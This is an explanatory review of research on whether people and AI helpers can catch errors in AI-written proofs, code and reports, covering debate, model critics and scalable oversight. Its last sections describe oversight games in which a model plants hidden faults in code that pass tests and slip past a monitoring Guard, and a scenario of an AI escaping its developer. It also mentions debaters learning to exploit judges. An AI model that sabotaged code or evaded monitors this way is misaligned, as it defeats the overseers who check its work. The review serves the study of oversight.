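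Peer review gives a rough estimate of how many problems a reviewer catches. In Kim and colleagues' data, a second human reviewer made the same point as the first 25.8% of the time. If each reviewer noticed problems independently from the same pool, a typical reviewer would catch about a quarter of them. The true figure is probably higher, because journals pick reviewers with different specialities and reviewers don't write down everything they notice.

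Professionals can also have narrower expertise than their job titles suggest. In one teaching video from Dong and colleagues' study, the narrator placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase of cell division. All twelve experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one said they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The AI system flagged the mistake.

### Are AI errors harder to catch than human ones?

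The best direct comparison suggests that AI errors aren't harder to catch than human ones, at least in scientific criticism, where Kim and colleagues' experts agreed more often about AI errors than about human ones. Teachers in the experiment by Goulas and colleagues corrected an overly harsh mark less fully when they thought an AI had given it, but the mark was the same in both cases, so the difference reflects trust rather than the errors themselves. The figures of 44% for AI scores of videos and 80% to 89% for radiology reports come from tasks too different to compare. In code, the clearest difference is that fewer people check AI-written work.

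To measure the difference properly, researchers would have to plant the same errors in human and AI versions of the same text and give both to the same professionals. Even that would miss the mistakes that only an AI tends to make. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' study looked for familiar faults and overlooked others, and a clinician reading a note may likewise check the dose and the diagnosis but not whether the examination took place. The doctor who made the telephone call would know there was no examination if she read that line, but a colleague reading the note a month later might have no reason to doubt it.

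## Can mathematicians still reliably check AI-written proofs?

Checking proofs is a strict test of a reader because one false step that nobody can repair invalidates a proof, whereas a clinical note can be useful despite a small mistake. The readers are about as expert as evaluators get, since journals and benchmarks look for referees who work on the same kind of mathematics. For some results, someone also writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a computer checks every step, which gives a verdict that doesn't depend on a reader.

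### How often graders agree

*IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) collected 77 research-level problems from mathematicians and had AI models write proofs. Each problem's author graded the proofs from 0 (no progress) to 3 (complete solution) without knowing which model had written them. To test the grading, several people independently graded answers to 43 of the problems, which gave 144 pairs of grades.

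| Judgement | Pairs that agreed |
|---|---|
| Overall grade, exactly | 56.2% |
| Overall grade, within one point | 89.6% |
| Is the end result correct? | 93.7% |
| Does the answer cite invented facts? | 74.4% |
| Is there a calculation error? | 70.4% |
| Is the logic faulty? | 66.7% |

Graders agreed most on whether the end result was right and least on whether the logic was faulty, which is the main thing a proof checker has to decide. They agreed about the logic 66.7% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6, which was particularly weak in this respect, had its logic marked as faulty in 40% of answers. If each grader marked faults at that rate, two graders marking at random would agree 52% of the time, so 66.7% is only modestly better than chance. At the same rate, when one grader found faulty logic, the other would also find it about 58% of the time.

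The 89.6% is also less reassuring than it looks, because two people picking scores at random on a four-point scale would be within one point of each other 62.5% of the time. A one-point difference can also mean that one grader judged the proof complete and the other did not.

Schmitt and colleagues found that some of the disagreements arose because the second grader didn't know that a theorem the model had cited existed, and so marked a correct solution as wrong. They expect this to happen less often with their usual graders, who wrote the questions and know the subject better.

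The models' mistakes were also easy to overlook. A flawed proof often contained just one unjustified assumption or false claim that made the problem much easier, and the model might confidently present it as a "well-known result". Different models sometimes took the same shortcut independently, so a reader who compared their answers could mistake agreement for confirmation.

Graders agreed more closely on competition problems. For *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025), five experts with strong competition backgrounds scored 435 proofs from 0 to 7. On the 41% of proofs that more than one expert scored, the scores were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time, compared with 34% for random scoring.

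But these graders had a marking scheme for each problem and had practised together beforehand. Many of the proofs were also plainly bad, which makes agreement easier. Even the strongest model scored 6 or more on fewer than 30% of the problems, and all the models were from 2025 and have since been superseded.

### The First Proof rounds

The First Proof project tests AI systems on problems that mathematicians have solved but not published, so the models can't look up the answers. *First Proof* (2026) introduced the first ten problems in February and noted that, for now, a human expert has to assess the answers. In that round, the organisers left the assessment to informal discussion.

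Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe a stricter test in June. They ran four systems themselves on ten new problems and recruited 30 specialists as referees. One system gave no answer to one problem because of a technical fault, which left 39 proofs. Two or three referees read each proof without knowing which system had written it, and the editors combined their reports into one of four verdicts:

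- *Essentially flawless*: any remaining objections are about style.
- *Minor revisions*: the citations are poor, or a specialist could fix the errors so reliably that nobody would need to check the correction.
- *Major revisions*: the strategy may work, but carrying it out needs significant further work.
- *Reject*: the strategy is not clearly salvageable.

The first two count as a pass.

| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Reject |
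|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

Seventeen of the 39 proofs passed, and at least one system solved seven of the ten problems. One of the passing proofs impressed the referees with a new approach that differed from the authors' own.

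Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, used some of this material to test automatic proof checkers. Their set has 13 flawed proofs and 3 correct ones, and records 24 errors that experts found. It leaves out one of the systems, so it isn't a random sample, and 81% of its proofs are flawed, whereas 56% of all 39 failed. The flawed proofs have nearly two known errors each on average, so a referee who misses one may still reject the proof because of another.

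First Proof published a third round on 14 October. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), ProofCouncil passed nine of the ten new problems, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed seven, and three other systems passed four, three and none. The problems and the scoring had both changed, so these results can't show how much the systems improved after June.

A pass now required an average correctness score of at least 0.5 from the referees, so a proof could pass with minor, easily corrected errors. An average can hide disagreement, since one referee's high score can offset another's low one. Averaging is a strange way to judge a proof, because a referee who finds a real error is right no matter how many others approve.

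The new design also included the burden of reading wrong proofs in the evaluation. Referees may have to read many of them, since models in IMProofBench almost always claimed a solution, even to unsolved problems.

### Did the referees miss errors?

The editors' summaries of the June round give little sign that referees missed fatal errors their colleagues caught. According to the summaries, all the referees wanted major revisions or rejection for most of the 22 failed proofs, and no summary mentions a referee who would have passed a failed proof. If two referees had each independently missed a fatal error one time in five, they would have disagreed about roughly a third of the flawed proofs.

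However, many of the failures were easy to spot. Some submissions admitted that they were only partial solutions, and two tried to prove a false statement. Another quoted a theorem almost identical to the problem and cited a paper that doesn't contain it, which all three referees noticed.

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's attempt at a problem about random processes was a harder test. The proof needed a property to hold at every point, but it cited a result that guarantees the property only "almost everywhere", which allows exceptions on a negligible set. The whole argument depended on this step. All three referees rejected the proof, though the editors thought a non-expert would find the error subtle.

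This fits a pattern that Abouzaid and colleagues saw in many of the reports. The AI proofs tended to give routine steps in great detail and skip the hardest ones, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments" or to papers that didn't contain the result. A reader who checked every line with equal care would therefore spend most of her effort on the steps least likely to be wrong.

Referees also sometimes suspected errors that weren't there. One found a step unclear in a proof about paper Möbius bands, but the step followed from a formula in some linear algebra textbooks.

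These referees had advantages that journal referees usually lack. They could compare the AI proofs with the authors' solutions, and they read several attempts at the same problem. They also met in person for two days and could ask one another mathematical questions, although they were told to reach their own judgements. Some of their agreement may come from these conversations.

Errors that every referee missed are harder to count. When two people search independently, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of the total:

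total errors ≈ (errors found by the first × errors found by the second) / errors found by both.

Suppose one referee finds ten errors in a proof and another finds nine, with six in common. The first found six of the second's nine, so she probably catches about two thirds of all errors. If her ten are two thirds of the total, the proof would have about 15 errors. Together the referees found 13, so about two remain.

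First Proof has published its referee reports, so someone could try this, but the estimate would be unreliable. Conversations between referees would increase the overlap and make the number of missed errors look too small, as would errors that are hard for everyone to see. A referee who stops looking after finding a fatal error would reduce the overlap and make the number look too large.

The number of wrong proofs among the 17 that passed depends heavily on how often referees miss fatal errors. If two referees each independently miss a fatal error 20% of the time, both miss it 4% of the time, and roughly one of the 17 would be wrong. If each misses it 40% of the time, roughly four would be wrong.

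No First Proof solution that passed seems to have been reported wrong since, though few people may have reread the proofs. *ProofCouncil* (2026), written by that system's developers, describes a more thorough check of a different AI proof. Because one of the developers had supplied the problem, three outside experts examined the solution and judged it likely to be correct. That developer and the experts have since verified most of it while preparing a follow-up paper.

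Errors in human proofs also escape notice. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 mathematics papers containing 109 mistakes that their authors later corrected. They chose these papers because of the corrections, so the collection doesn't show how common such mistakes are.

### What a formal proof settles

First Proof uses its referees' verdicts as the gold labels, so it can't measure how often the referees accept incorrect proofs. Formal proofs can provide independent labels.

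Barkallah and colleagues give two reasons why formal proofs are easy to check. Every symbol and step has a single meaning, and the proof consists of parts, each with its premises and conclusion stated. A computer can check each part separately, whereas the reader of an ordinary proof has to keep track of long chains of dependencies.

Writing a formal proof is the slow part. Existing libraries lack many of the concepts in modern research, and formalising a result can take experts months or years, even with substantial help from AI. Formalisation may be getting faster. In September, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, the company said its model took 88 hours to find the solution and formalising and verifying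 it took another 17.

People still have to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. In First Proof, one submission used an invented definition of the central concept, and another proved a weaker theorem than the problem required. If the steps had been valid, a computer would have accepted formal versions of both. Spotting such a mismatch takes a mathematician who knows the subject, but she may need to read only the definitions and the theorem, which are usually much shorter than the proof.

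Formal proofs are also better at confirming sound results than at exposing faulty ones. When nobody manages to formalise a proof, the reason may be an error, a missing library or a lack of time. Researchers could use formally proved results to measure how often mathematicians reject correct work, but they would still need proofs with known errors to measure how often mathematicians accept faulty work.

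### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written largely by an unreleased model and covering 372 groups of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and released the results it considered significant. The mathematicians OpenAI consulted about the release have not endorsed the findings.

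About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to OpenAI's repository, cited in late November by Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If each of the 372 groups counts as one main result, about 156 have Lean proofs and 216 don't. OpenAI says some of the results without a Lean proof may contain errors.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of publication because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction the other two relied on. The company also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, assumptions and citations.

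Reports differ on who found the sign error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, drawing on the news site Retraction Watch, says OpenAI attributed the discovery to an internal audit. Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, says the withdrawals came after experts noticed a significant error. Only the second account would show that outside mathematicians caught a mistake the company had missed.

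The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts make up 2.4% of the 722. The true error rate could be higher or lower, because mathematicians can't have checked every manuscript in so short a time, and some of the revisions may have been trivial. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told *Scientific American* that he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was most concerned about the proofs that nobody had verified in Lean.

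First Proof used 30 referees for 39 proofs of at most 12 pages each. At that ratio, checking all 722 manuscripts by hand would take about 555 specialists, even if every manuscript were that short. Refereeing a random sample of the manuscripts without Lean proofs would take far fewer people and give a usable estimate of the error rate, but nobody seems to have done it.

### Proofs that are hard to read

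Some mathematicians gave up on the manuscripts before they could judge whether the proofs were right. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

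AI-written proofs vary in quality, and one mathematician noticed that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better. An editor who rejects a proof because it is unreadable may be rejecting a correct one.

Part of the difficulty may come from how AI proofs use earlier results. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*. Each proof could use only the definitions, axioms and propositions that came before it. They then compared the results each proof cited with those cited in Thomas Heath's standard English translation.

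Similarity here is the number of citations that two proofs share, divided by the number of different citations in the two combined. It averaged about 0.68 between AI proofs of the same proposition and 0.37 between AI and human proofs. About 40% of the AI citations were to definitions and axioms, compared with 13% of the human ones. The AI proofs were also longer, averaging 375 words for GPT-6 Astra, 568 for Opus and 702 for Fable, compared with 314 for Heath's.

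Li and colleagues describe this style as building from the ground up. Human authors more often cite an established theorem, which a reader may recognise and accept at once, so building from the ground up gives the reader more steps to check. Referees in First Proof also complained that one submission proved statements no mathematician would have bothered to prove.

The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Heath's text often leaves definitions and axioms implicit, while the researchers told the models to list everything they used. Most of the AI proofs followed the same logical path as Heath's and cited it in more or less detail. Results from classical geometry and number theory may also not apply well to research papers, where the AI systems in First Proof often failed to cite the work they relied on.

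The AI proofs of Euclid's propositions also contained few errors. After reviewing the suspect cases, experts judged 26 of Opus's 1,395 proofs (1.9%) faulty. An automatic check found no errors in the proofs by the two newer models. The faulty proofs were mostly of complicated propositions, for which Heath's proofs averaged 755 words.

Li and colleagues didn't ask readers to find errors in the AI and human proofs, so their study doesn't show whether the AI style makes mistakes harder to catch. Euclid's propositions would work well for an experiment with planted errors, because both human and AI proofs of them already exist.

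## Can AI assistance restore evaluator accuracy?

Most AI output will never be checked as closely as First Proof's 39 proofs, which 30 specialists refereed. Some developers have instead tried giving evaluators an AI model as a helper. A company that builds a better programming model can train the same model to review code, so the helper can improve along with the system it checks, while people's abilities stay much the same. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument and tests it on code.

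The method goes back to Saunders and colleagues, who in 2022 trained models to write critiques pointing out errors in answers to questions. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports their finding that larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise, but were also better critics.

### Model critics for code

McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT to review code that ChatGPT had written. They had contractors insert bugs into ChatGPT's code so that the errors would be known.

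1. The contractor edited the program to add a subtle bug, then described the bug as if they had found it while reviewing the code.
2. The contractor checked that an existing critic model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers didn't strictly enforce this.
3. The contractor rated several critiques of the program on whether they caught the bug, overlooked other serious problems, or included invented bugs and trivial complaints.

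The researchers then used RLHF to train CriticGPT on these ratings.

For comparison, other contractors reviewed programs without help. They came from the pool that rated answers for ChatGPT's training and had a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and consult manuals, and took a median of about 50 minutes per program. Both CriticGPT and an ordinary version of ChatGPT still caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. The paper shows the catch rates only in a chart. Raters who didn't know who wrote each critique preferred the models' critiques more than 80% of the time.

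McAleese and colleagues give three explanations, starting with the one they think matters most:

- The contractors wrote shorter reviews with fewer comments.
- They sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge, for example of a particular Python library.
- Some of the bugs were simply hard to spot.

More time would probably not have helped much with the missing knowledge. The researchers also think some people could outperform the models, and that their contractors represent the people who produce training data rather than the best human reviewers.

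The choice of bugs could have favoured either the human critics or CriticGPT. Contractors looked for bugs that a critic model sometimes missed, which made the test harder for models, but CriticGPT had trained on bugs of the same kind. On programs with natural errors that a person had already caught, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones only 63% of the time. Those errors were easier for people to find, so CriticGPT's true advantage on natural errors may be larger.

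### Invented bugs

CriticGPT also flagged many more nonexistent bugs than the contractors did. Models that flagged more nonexistent bugs generally caught more real ones too, since a longer list is more likely to include a real bug.

McAleese and colleagues then had contractors start from a critique written by CriticGPT. The contractors often kept or deleted its comments, and less often added their own. These joint reviews were more complete than reviews contractors wrote alone, and caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT's. They contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's reviews, but more than those contractors wrote alone.

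Whether an AI critic makes evaluators more accurate depends on how often the code is correct. In a hypothetical example, a critic halves the share of incorrect programs that evaluators accept, but its false alarms also lead them to reject more correct programs.

| | Without the critic | With the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Right programs accepted | 95% | 80% |
| Wrong programs accepted | 60% | 30% |
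| Accuracy if 60% of programs are right | 73% | 76% |
| Accuracy if 95% of programs are right | about 92% | about 80% |

The critic slightly improves accuracy for the weaker programmer and considerably lowers it for the stronger one. It would still help a developer who trains on the verdicts, because it widens the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong programs from 35 percentage points to 50. McAleese and colleagues say they don't know which balance between real and invented bugs is best for training, because testing each setting would require separate data collection and training.

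The researchers measured evaluators' accuracy directly in only one set of experiments, and the results were broadly negative. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming-competition problem and had 20 minutes, without running the code, to pick the one that worked. Critiques from an early critic model made no significant difference. The researchers suspect that the critic was at a disadvantage, because they had sampled many attempts to get a working solution but only one critique of each solution. The critic therefore gave no significant help on problems at the edge of the model's ability, where people most need it.

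Critics may be more useful for choosing which answers people should check again. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training examples, mostly not code, that a contractor had rated flawless. When it flagged a problem, another contractor read the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second contractor lowered the rating that much only 6% of the time. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and the contractors may have deferred to it. But they rejected or played down the critique in the other 76% of cases, so they weren't simply agreeing with it.

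### Debate when the judge lacks information

Another kind of help is debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 and which worked well in the experiment by Khan and colleagues. Other studies have had mixed results, which Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, summarise:

- In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates didn't help people answer hard reading questions.
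- In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate worked better than consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't.
- In 2024, Kenton and colleagues had weaker AI models judge stronger ones. Without a hidden text, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

Elasky and colleagues suggest that some of the gains in the reading experiments came from finding evidence for the judge, not from improving the judge's checking. A judge who hasn't read a story may need only the right quotation to answer correctly, but one who can't follow a program already has the whole program in front of her, and more text from a debater may be just as hard to evaluate.

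Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people who lacked relevant expertise, rather than access to a particular text. They had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Each person chose between two statements, one of them true, before and after reading a debate or questioning a single adviser. About half started with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

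| Kind of help | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gain from debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but the people in that group happened to start well below the 50% that guessing would give. A debate that only made them unsure enough to guess would also have raised their score. The percentages suggest that about 92 people judged debates on their own and about 80 had an adviser. Their final scores were 57.6% and 48.8% respectively, but with groups this small, the difference could be due to chance.

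The result agrees with Rahman et al.'s experiment on COVID-19 claims, in which debate raised people's accuracy by 6.9 points and a single adviser lowered it by 1.3. Voting also helped more than discussion. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, people who read a debate were no more accurate after discussing it with one another than before.

People's confidence after reading a debate also helped predict whether they were right. Those who were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone who read a debate. A developer could keep only the confident judgements, but would have to discard many others.

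AI judges gained less from the same debates. Accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2, but fell from 85.3% to 78.9% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 72.3% to 47.5% for Gemma 3 4B, a small model. The stronger judges already knew most of the answers, so the debaters could add little information.

### Debate when the judge can see everything

Elasky and colleagues tested AI judges on competition programming and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. The judges saw the whole problem and the proposed answer, so they lacked only the skill to check the answer. A stronger model proposed an answer and argued for it, a critic built from the same model agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model decided whether the answer was right. The researchers compared this set-up with one that had no critic.

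They scored the judges separately on identifying right answers and identifying wrong ones, then averaged the two scores, so that a judge who approved everything would do badly. They also examined the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judge had checked the answer itself.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Change in score with a critic | Judge's own checking, without and with a critic |
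|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points | 67%, 53% |

With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair shrank to 7.3 points, but the pattern was the same. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge largely summarised the critic's assessment instead of checking for itself.

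With the critic's help, the judge's false acceptance rate fell by 7 to 10 points, and the judge rejected about as many correct answers as before. Its score was within three points of the critic's. A judge that relies on a critic in this way can do only about as well as the critic.

The critic's first statement accounted for the whole gain. Further rounds changed at most 6% of verdicts, so a single critique of the kind Saunders and colleagues introduced may be as useful as a full debate when the judge can see everything. But Elasky and colleagues tested only five pairs of models and no people, and they don't know whether the result holds for tasks without a clear right answer.

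People may also struggle to check what an AI assistant tells them. In *Confirmation bias*, participants researched GPT-4's wrong answers and became more confident in them.

Researchers have also started training models through debate, which puts more pressure on the judge than a one-off test. Carro and colleagues cite Kenton and colleagues' 2026 finding that debate training led to less reward exploitation than ordinary training on AI feedback. They also cite a study by Wells and colleagues in which debate training improved accuracy in maths, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Kirchner and colleagues dealt with this in their prover–verifier game by retraining the verifier after each round, which is harder to do with people.

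### How often AI judges miss errors

If helpers set the limit, it matters how well they find errors on their own. *Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI judges on research agents, which search the web over many steps and write a report. A model added one error to a single step or passage of an agent's work, leaving the rest unchanged, and two people checked each pair of original and altered versions. Each judge scored the two versions separately.

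| Where the error was | Pairs | Best judge | Original scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 140 | gpt-oss-120B | 45.7% |
| Use of tools, such as web search | 132 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 54.5% |
| Final report | 200 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 47.5% |

A tie counted as a miss, so these scores aren't comparable with the 50% expected from guessing between two options. A judge with a coarse scale may notice a flaw and still give both versions the same score. But a developer who trains on the scores doesn't benefit from the judge noticing a flaw if the scores stay the same.

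No judge was reliable across all three kinds of error. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 53.0% on tool use but only 19.3% on reasoning. GPT-5.4 caught 90.9% of one type of tool error but 37.0% of another, in which the agent made claims that the tool results didn't support.

Judges did better when they scored single steps or passages using a list of criteria. On reports, this raised GPT-5.4 from 38.0% to 55.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 32.5% to 56.9%. Judges did worse when they had to find the original among several flawed versions, which is similar to when a developer has a judge pick the best of many attempts.

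Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, choosing errors that should cost a set number of the seven available points. They measured agreement using quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large differences in marks more than small ones.

Two experts had an agreement score of 0.76 with each other. In the main comparison, no AI grader reached 0.70 with the experts, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme. Without these, the best AI grader reached 0.53. The 0.53 figure is more relevant to research, where a new theorem has no reference solution or marking scheme.

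Many of the AI graders were too generous. Even with the most common of 16 grades, Gemini 3 Pro gave about 1.4 points too many on average and Kimi K2.5 about 2.2, while DeepSeek V4 Flash gave 0.6 too few. Using the most common grade helped only a little, as one would expect if a model makes much the same mistake each time.

Ospanov and colleagues got better results by having the model defend each possible grade and then spend more effort on the most plausible ones. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with the experts from 0.45 to 0.63 but hardly changed DeepSeek's. The method also needs a reference solution.

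### Errors that the helper shares

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) found in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that AI judges often fail to recognise a correction that came from a user. They had a model plant one error in each of 2,000 answers to hard questions, for example by swapping the name of one software library for another. Another model then revised each answer twice, once without help and once with a simulated user's comment explaining what was wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro then judged which revision was better.

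The useful cases are those where only the revision with the comment fixed the error, because a good judge should always choose that revision. The judge did so in 54.6% of these cases when Gemini 3 Flash wrote the revisions, and in 80.9% when Qwen3-8B, a much weaker model, wrote them. Both figures count ties as mistakes.

The judge could detect the planted errors. When it compared the original answers with the corrupted ones, which differed in little besides the errors, it preferred the original 97% to 99% of the time. Choosing between two revisions was harder because they also differed in wording and layout, and the revisions without user feedback contained more stylistic changes and fewer substantive ones.

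A helper that improves along with the system it checks may still miss many of the same errors. Errors that are too hard for Qwen3-8B are usually easy for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but those that are too hard for Gemini 3 Flash are often hard for Gemini 3.1 Pro too. In a further test, Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen3-8B's revisions and chose correctly on 87.7% of the questions where it could fix the planted error unaided, and on 72.2% of those where it had needed the comment.

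The comments in this part of the study came from the model that had planted the errors, so they show how much it helps to know the answer rather than what users know. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also used 1,000 comments from real conversations, where the judge chose the right revision in only 34% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen3-8B. Those figures are less certain because an automatic check decided which revisions had dealt with the user's complaint, and it agreed only weakly with a human annotator (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors). Real users can still have information that no judge can get by reading the answer, such as that a suggested command didn't work when they ran it.

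## Does accuracy fall in step with capability or drop at a threshold?

In an experiment by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro was about 81% accurate when judging revisions by a weak model and 55% accurate when judging revisions by a much stronger one. These two figures don't show how accurate it would be with a model of intermediate strength. People judging AI outputs may likewise lose a little accuracy with each stronger model, or they may judge well until a model passes some level of capability and then miss most of its errors.

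### What each hypothesis predicts

The gradual hypothesis is that each gain in capability reduces evaluators' accuracy by about the same amount. The threshold hypothesis is that accuracy hardly changes over a wide range of models and then falls steeply over a narrow one.

Suppose a developer tests her reviewers on three successive models, and they catch 80%, 75% and 70% of the errors. If the decline is gradual, she can expect about 65% for the next model and decide in advance when to stop relying on human review. If accuracy drops at a threshold, the reviewers might catch 80% of the errors on all three models and then 30% on the next, so she could not use good results on current models to predict how reviewers will do on the next one.

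The threshold could also lie in the evaluator's ability. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) suggests that debate between AI systems would correct a good judge's biases but exploit a poor judge's, so it would work only with judges above some level of ability. The paper calls this model "only intuition".

Carro and colleagues showed debates to AI judges, and the results only partly fit a threshold. GPT-5.2 became more accurate and the small Gemma model much less accurate, as we would expect with a threshold. But Claude Sonnet 4 also became less accurate, though it started out as accurate as GPT-5.2.

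### Ratings for the overseer and the overseen

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight changes with capability. They treat it as a game between a Guard, which tries to keep control, and a Houdini, which tries to get past it. Each model gets two ratings for each game, one for playing each role, worked out from its wins and losses as in chess. By the formula that Khan and colleagues used for debaters, the probability that the Guard wins is

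*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400)),

where the gap is the Houdini's rating minus the Guard's. Evenly matched players each win half the time. The Guard wins 24% of games at a gap of 200 points, 9% at 400 and 1% at 800.

The gap is in skill at the particular game, which isn't the same as general capability. Engels and colleagues assume that the two are related by a curve with three parts:

- Below some minimum capability, a model can't really play, so its rating is flat.
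- Above that minimum, its rating rises in a straight line as capability grows.
- Beyond a second point, extra capability brings no benefit and the rating is flat again. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, however clever they are.

They tested this on a counting game with a known winning strategy. Players take turns adding a number from one to four, and the player who reaches 21 wins. Language models wrote programs to play the game, and the programs played one another. The ratings followed the three-part pattern, with some deviations among the weaker models.

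This framework is compatible with both hypotheses, depending on how fast the overseen model's skill at the game rises. In a hypothetical example, a human evaluator starts with a 400-point advantage and her skill stays constant. The table shows how often she wins as the model's general capability grows, under three assumptions about how its skill at getting errors past her changes with that capability.

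| Gain in general capability | Skill rises 0.5 points per point | Skill rises 2 points per point | No rise for 200 points, then 4 per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| 100 | 88% | 76% | 91% |
| 200 | 85% | 50% | 91% |
| 300 | 81% | 24% | 50% |
| 400 | 76% | 9% | 9% |

The last two columns start and end at the same values, but a researcher who stopped testing at 200 points would report a serious decline in one case and none in the other.

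### Debate and three other games

Of the four games Engels and colleagues tested, debate is the closest to checking an answer. Two debaters argued for opposing answers over three rounds, and a judge who couldn't see the source text picked a winner. Thirteen models played, using 20 questions from each of four sets. On questions about common misconceptions, the models' ratings as judges rose with general capability, while their ratings as debaters stayed level. Two other sets gave similar results. On the fourth, which had yes-or-no questions, both ratings were mostly flat.

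Engels and colleagues expected the flat line for debaters because debate is adversarial. A stronger model presumably argues better both for the wrong answer and against it.

All the judges were AI models, and human judges don't improve with each new model release. If the debaters' capability really has no effect on judge accuracy, a human judge's accuracy should stay about the same as the debaters improve, with neither a gradual change nor a sudden drop. That would be encouraging for debate, but it wouldn't help people who read a single model's answer with no opposing argument.

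The slopes differed a good deal between games. In Mafia, a party game in which villagers try to identify a hidden killer, models improved in both roles, but faster as villagers. In a role-played scenario about an AI trying to escape from its developer, the monitors' rating rose while the escaping AI's stayed mostly level.

The results were least favourable to the overseer, called the Guard, in a game about sabotaged code. Its opponent, the Houdini, took a correct program and added a hidden fault that a chosen input would trigger. The Houdini won if the program still passed its original tests, gave the wrong output on that input and got past the Guard. The Houdini's rating rose steeply with capability, while the Guard's hardly rose.

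Oversight failed more often against stronger models mostly because more of their sabotaged programs worked, not because the Guards became less accurate. The Guards' false acceptance rate for working faults did not rise with the capability of the model that wrote them.

Engels and colleagues also estimated how often oversight would succeed if the overseen model's general rating were 400 points higher than the overseer's. The estimates were 52% for debate, 14% for Mafia, 10% for sabotaged code and 9% for the escape scenario. These figures assume oversight can be done in a chain, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Even then, the debate estimate is barely above the 50% a judge would get by guessing.

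These estimates go well beyond the data. The weakest and strongest models tested were only 274 points apart, and Engels and colleagues extended the fitted lines on the assumption that no rating levels off. Estimates made this way can't reveal a threshold beyond the tested range.

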